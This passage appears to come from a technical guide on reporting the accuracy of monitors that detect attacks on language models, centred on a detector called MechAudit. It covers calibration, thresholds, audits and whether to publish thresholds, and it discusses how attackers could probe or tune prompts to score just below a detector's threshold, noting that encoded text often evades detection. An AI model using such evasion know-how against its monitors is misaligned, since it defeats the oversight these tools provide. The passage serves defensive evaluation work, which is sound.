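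Guo and colleagues tested MechAudit on language models for which they hadn't calibrated it, and on categories of attack it hadn't seen. AUROC was still 0.915, but the TPR fell to 5.0%, which they attribute to the lack of calibration for each model. Most of the attacks probably no longer scored above the highest-scoring harmless texts. A threshold that was too high is a less likely explanation, because the realised FPR averaged 0.69%, almost the same as on calibrated models, which left little of the false-positive budget unused. Calibration for a new model would also rescale the activations before MechAudit scores them, so it could change the ranking as well as the threshold. But the FPR is an average over five models, and could hide thresholds that were too high for some and too low for others. A separate ROC curve for each model would show whether the ranking or the threshold caused the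 drop.

A report can include an oracle figure if it labels the figure as an upper bound for the test data and never presents it as expected performance. In the sample report, the committed threshold's detection rate is 2.8 percentage points below the oracle threshold's because the committed threshold leaves a safety margin. It produces 171 false alarms, and the budget allows 200. A larger gap would be a reason to collect more calibration data or look for a shift in the scores. The difference between actual and minimum cost can be used in the same way.

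Oracle figures can also show that a plan isn't worth pursuing. Shire and Kim used one to argue that no threshold would solve their detectors' problem with harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Guo and colleagues tested a version of MechAudit that receives a label no operator would have, identifying the part of the system under attack, and they mark the result as "nondeployable". This version caught 84.4% of attacks, compared with 81.1% without the label, so a tool for guessing the label would probably add little.

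### What to redo after a change

A report describes one detector on one population, so some of its figures expire when either changes.

| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| The detector, including its prompt or reference examples | Threshold, both error rates, curve and precision |
| The monitored model, if the detector reads its activations | The same, using activations from the new model |
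| Harmless traffic | Calibration set, threshold, FPR, curve and precision, and TPR at the new threshold |
| Attacks | TPR for each family, curve and precision; also the threshold, if its rule uses attacks |
| Only the base rate | Precision; also the threshold, if its rule uses the base rate |

Guo and colleagues require new harmless reference data and new thresholds for every new model and after a change to the software that runs it. The operator also has to remeasure the TPR, because MechAudit's FPR looked normal on the uncalibrated models.

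Developers who use a test set to reset the threshold need another test set to measure the result. The MechAudit protocol forbids using final test results to revise the detector or its thresholds, and any necessary correction invalidates the affected results. For medical models, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to describe any recalibration after an evaluation and report how the updated model performs.

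### Would publishing the threshold help attackers?

A published threshold is of little use to attackers who can't see the detector's scores, though a company may worry that they will use it to write prompts that score just below it. Anyone who can send requests to the system can already search for the boundary by trial and error, because each refusal or answer gives some evidence of which side a prompt is on. The risk is greater when attackers have their own copy of the detector, because they can revise a prompt in private and use the threshold to judge when it is ready to send. Even without the threshold, they could keep lowering the score as far as possible.

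Results by attack family are more useful to an attacker than the rest of the report. The sample report, for example, shows that encoded text usually gets through. A company could publish the lowest TPR without naming the attack family. It could still publish the rule, the dates, the overall error rates, the FPR for each group of users and the precision, which customers and wrongly blocked users need most.

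Guo and colleagues divide their material similarly. They publish MechAudit's design and overall results, citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if opponents know how it works. They restrict access to harmful requests and outputs, working poisoned records and tampered models. They count the thresholds among the components a defender must be able to trust, so the defender must protect them from tampering but doesn't necessarily have to keep them secret. They haven't tested MechAudit against attackers who adapt to it, so their results don't measure how much disclosure would weaken it.

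A company that withholds its threshold and the attack families its detector handles poorly from the public can give them to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, along with the score and true label of every test case. The auditors can then recalculate the error rates, intervals and curve. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* has an item on whether a test's outputs are stored and auditable. Auditors should also run their own harmless cases and attacks through the detector, because recalculation can't reveal which awkward cases the company left out.

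The company can also prove that it froze the threshold before the test. On the day of the freeze, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the file containing the threshold, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. After the test, the auditors check that the file still produces the same hash. An outsider could discover a threshold such as 2.39 by hashing the few plausible values until one matched, so the company should add a long random string to the file before hashing it and show that string only to the auditors.
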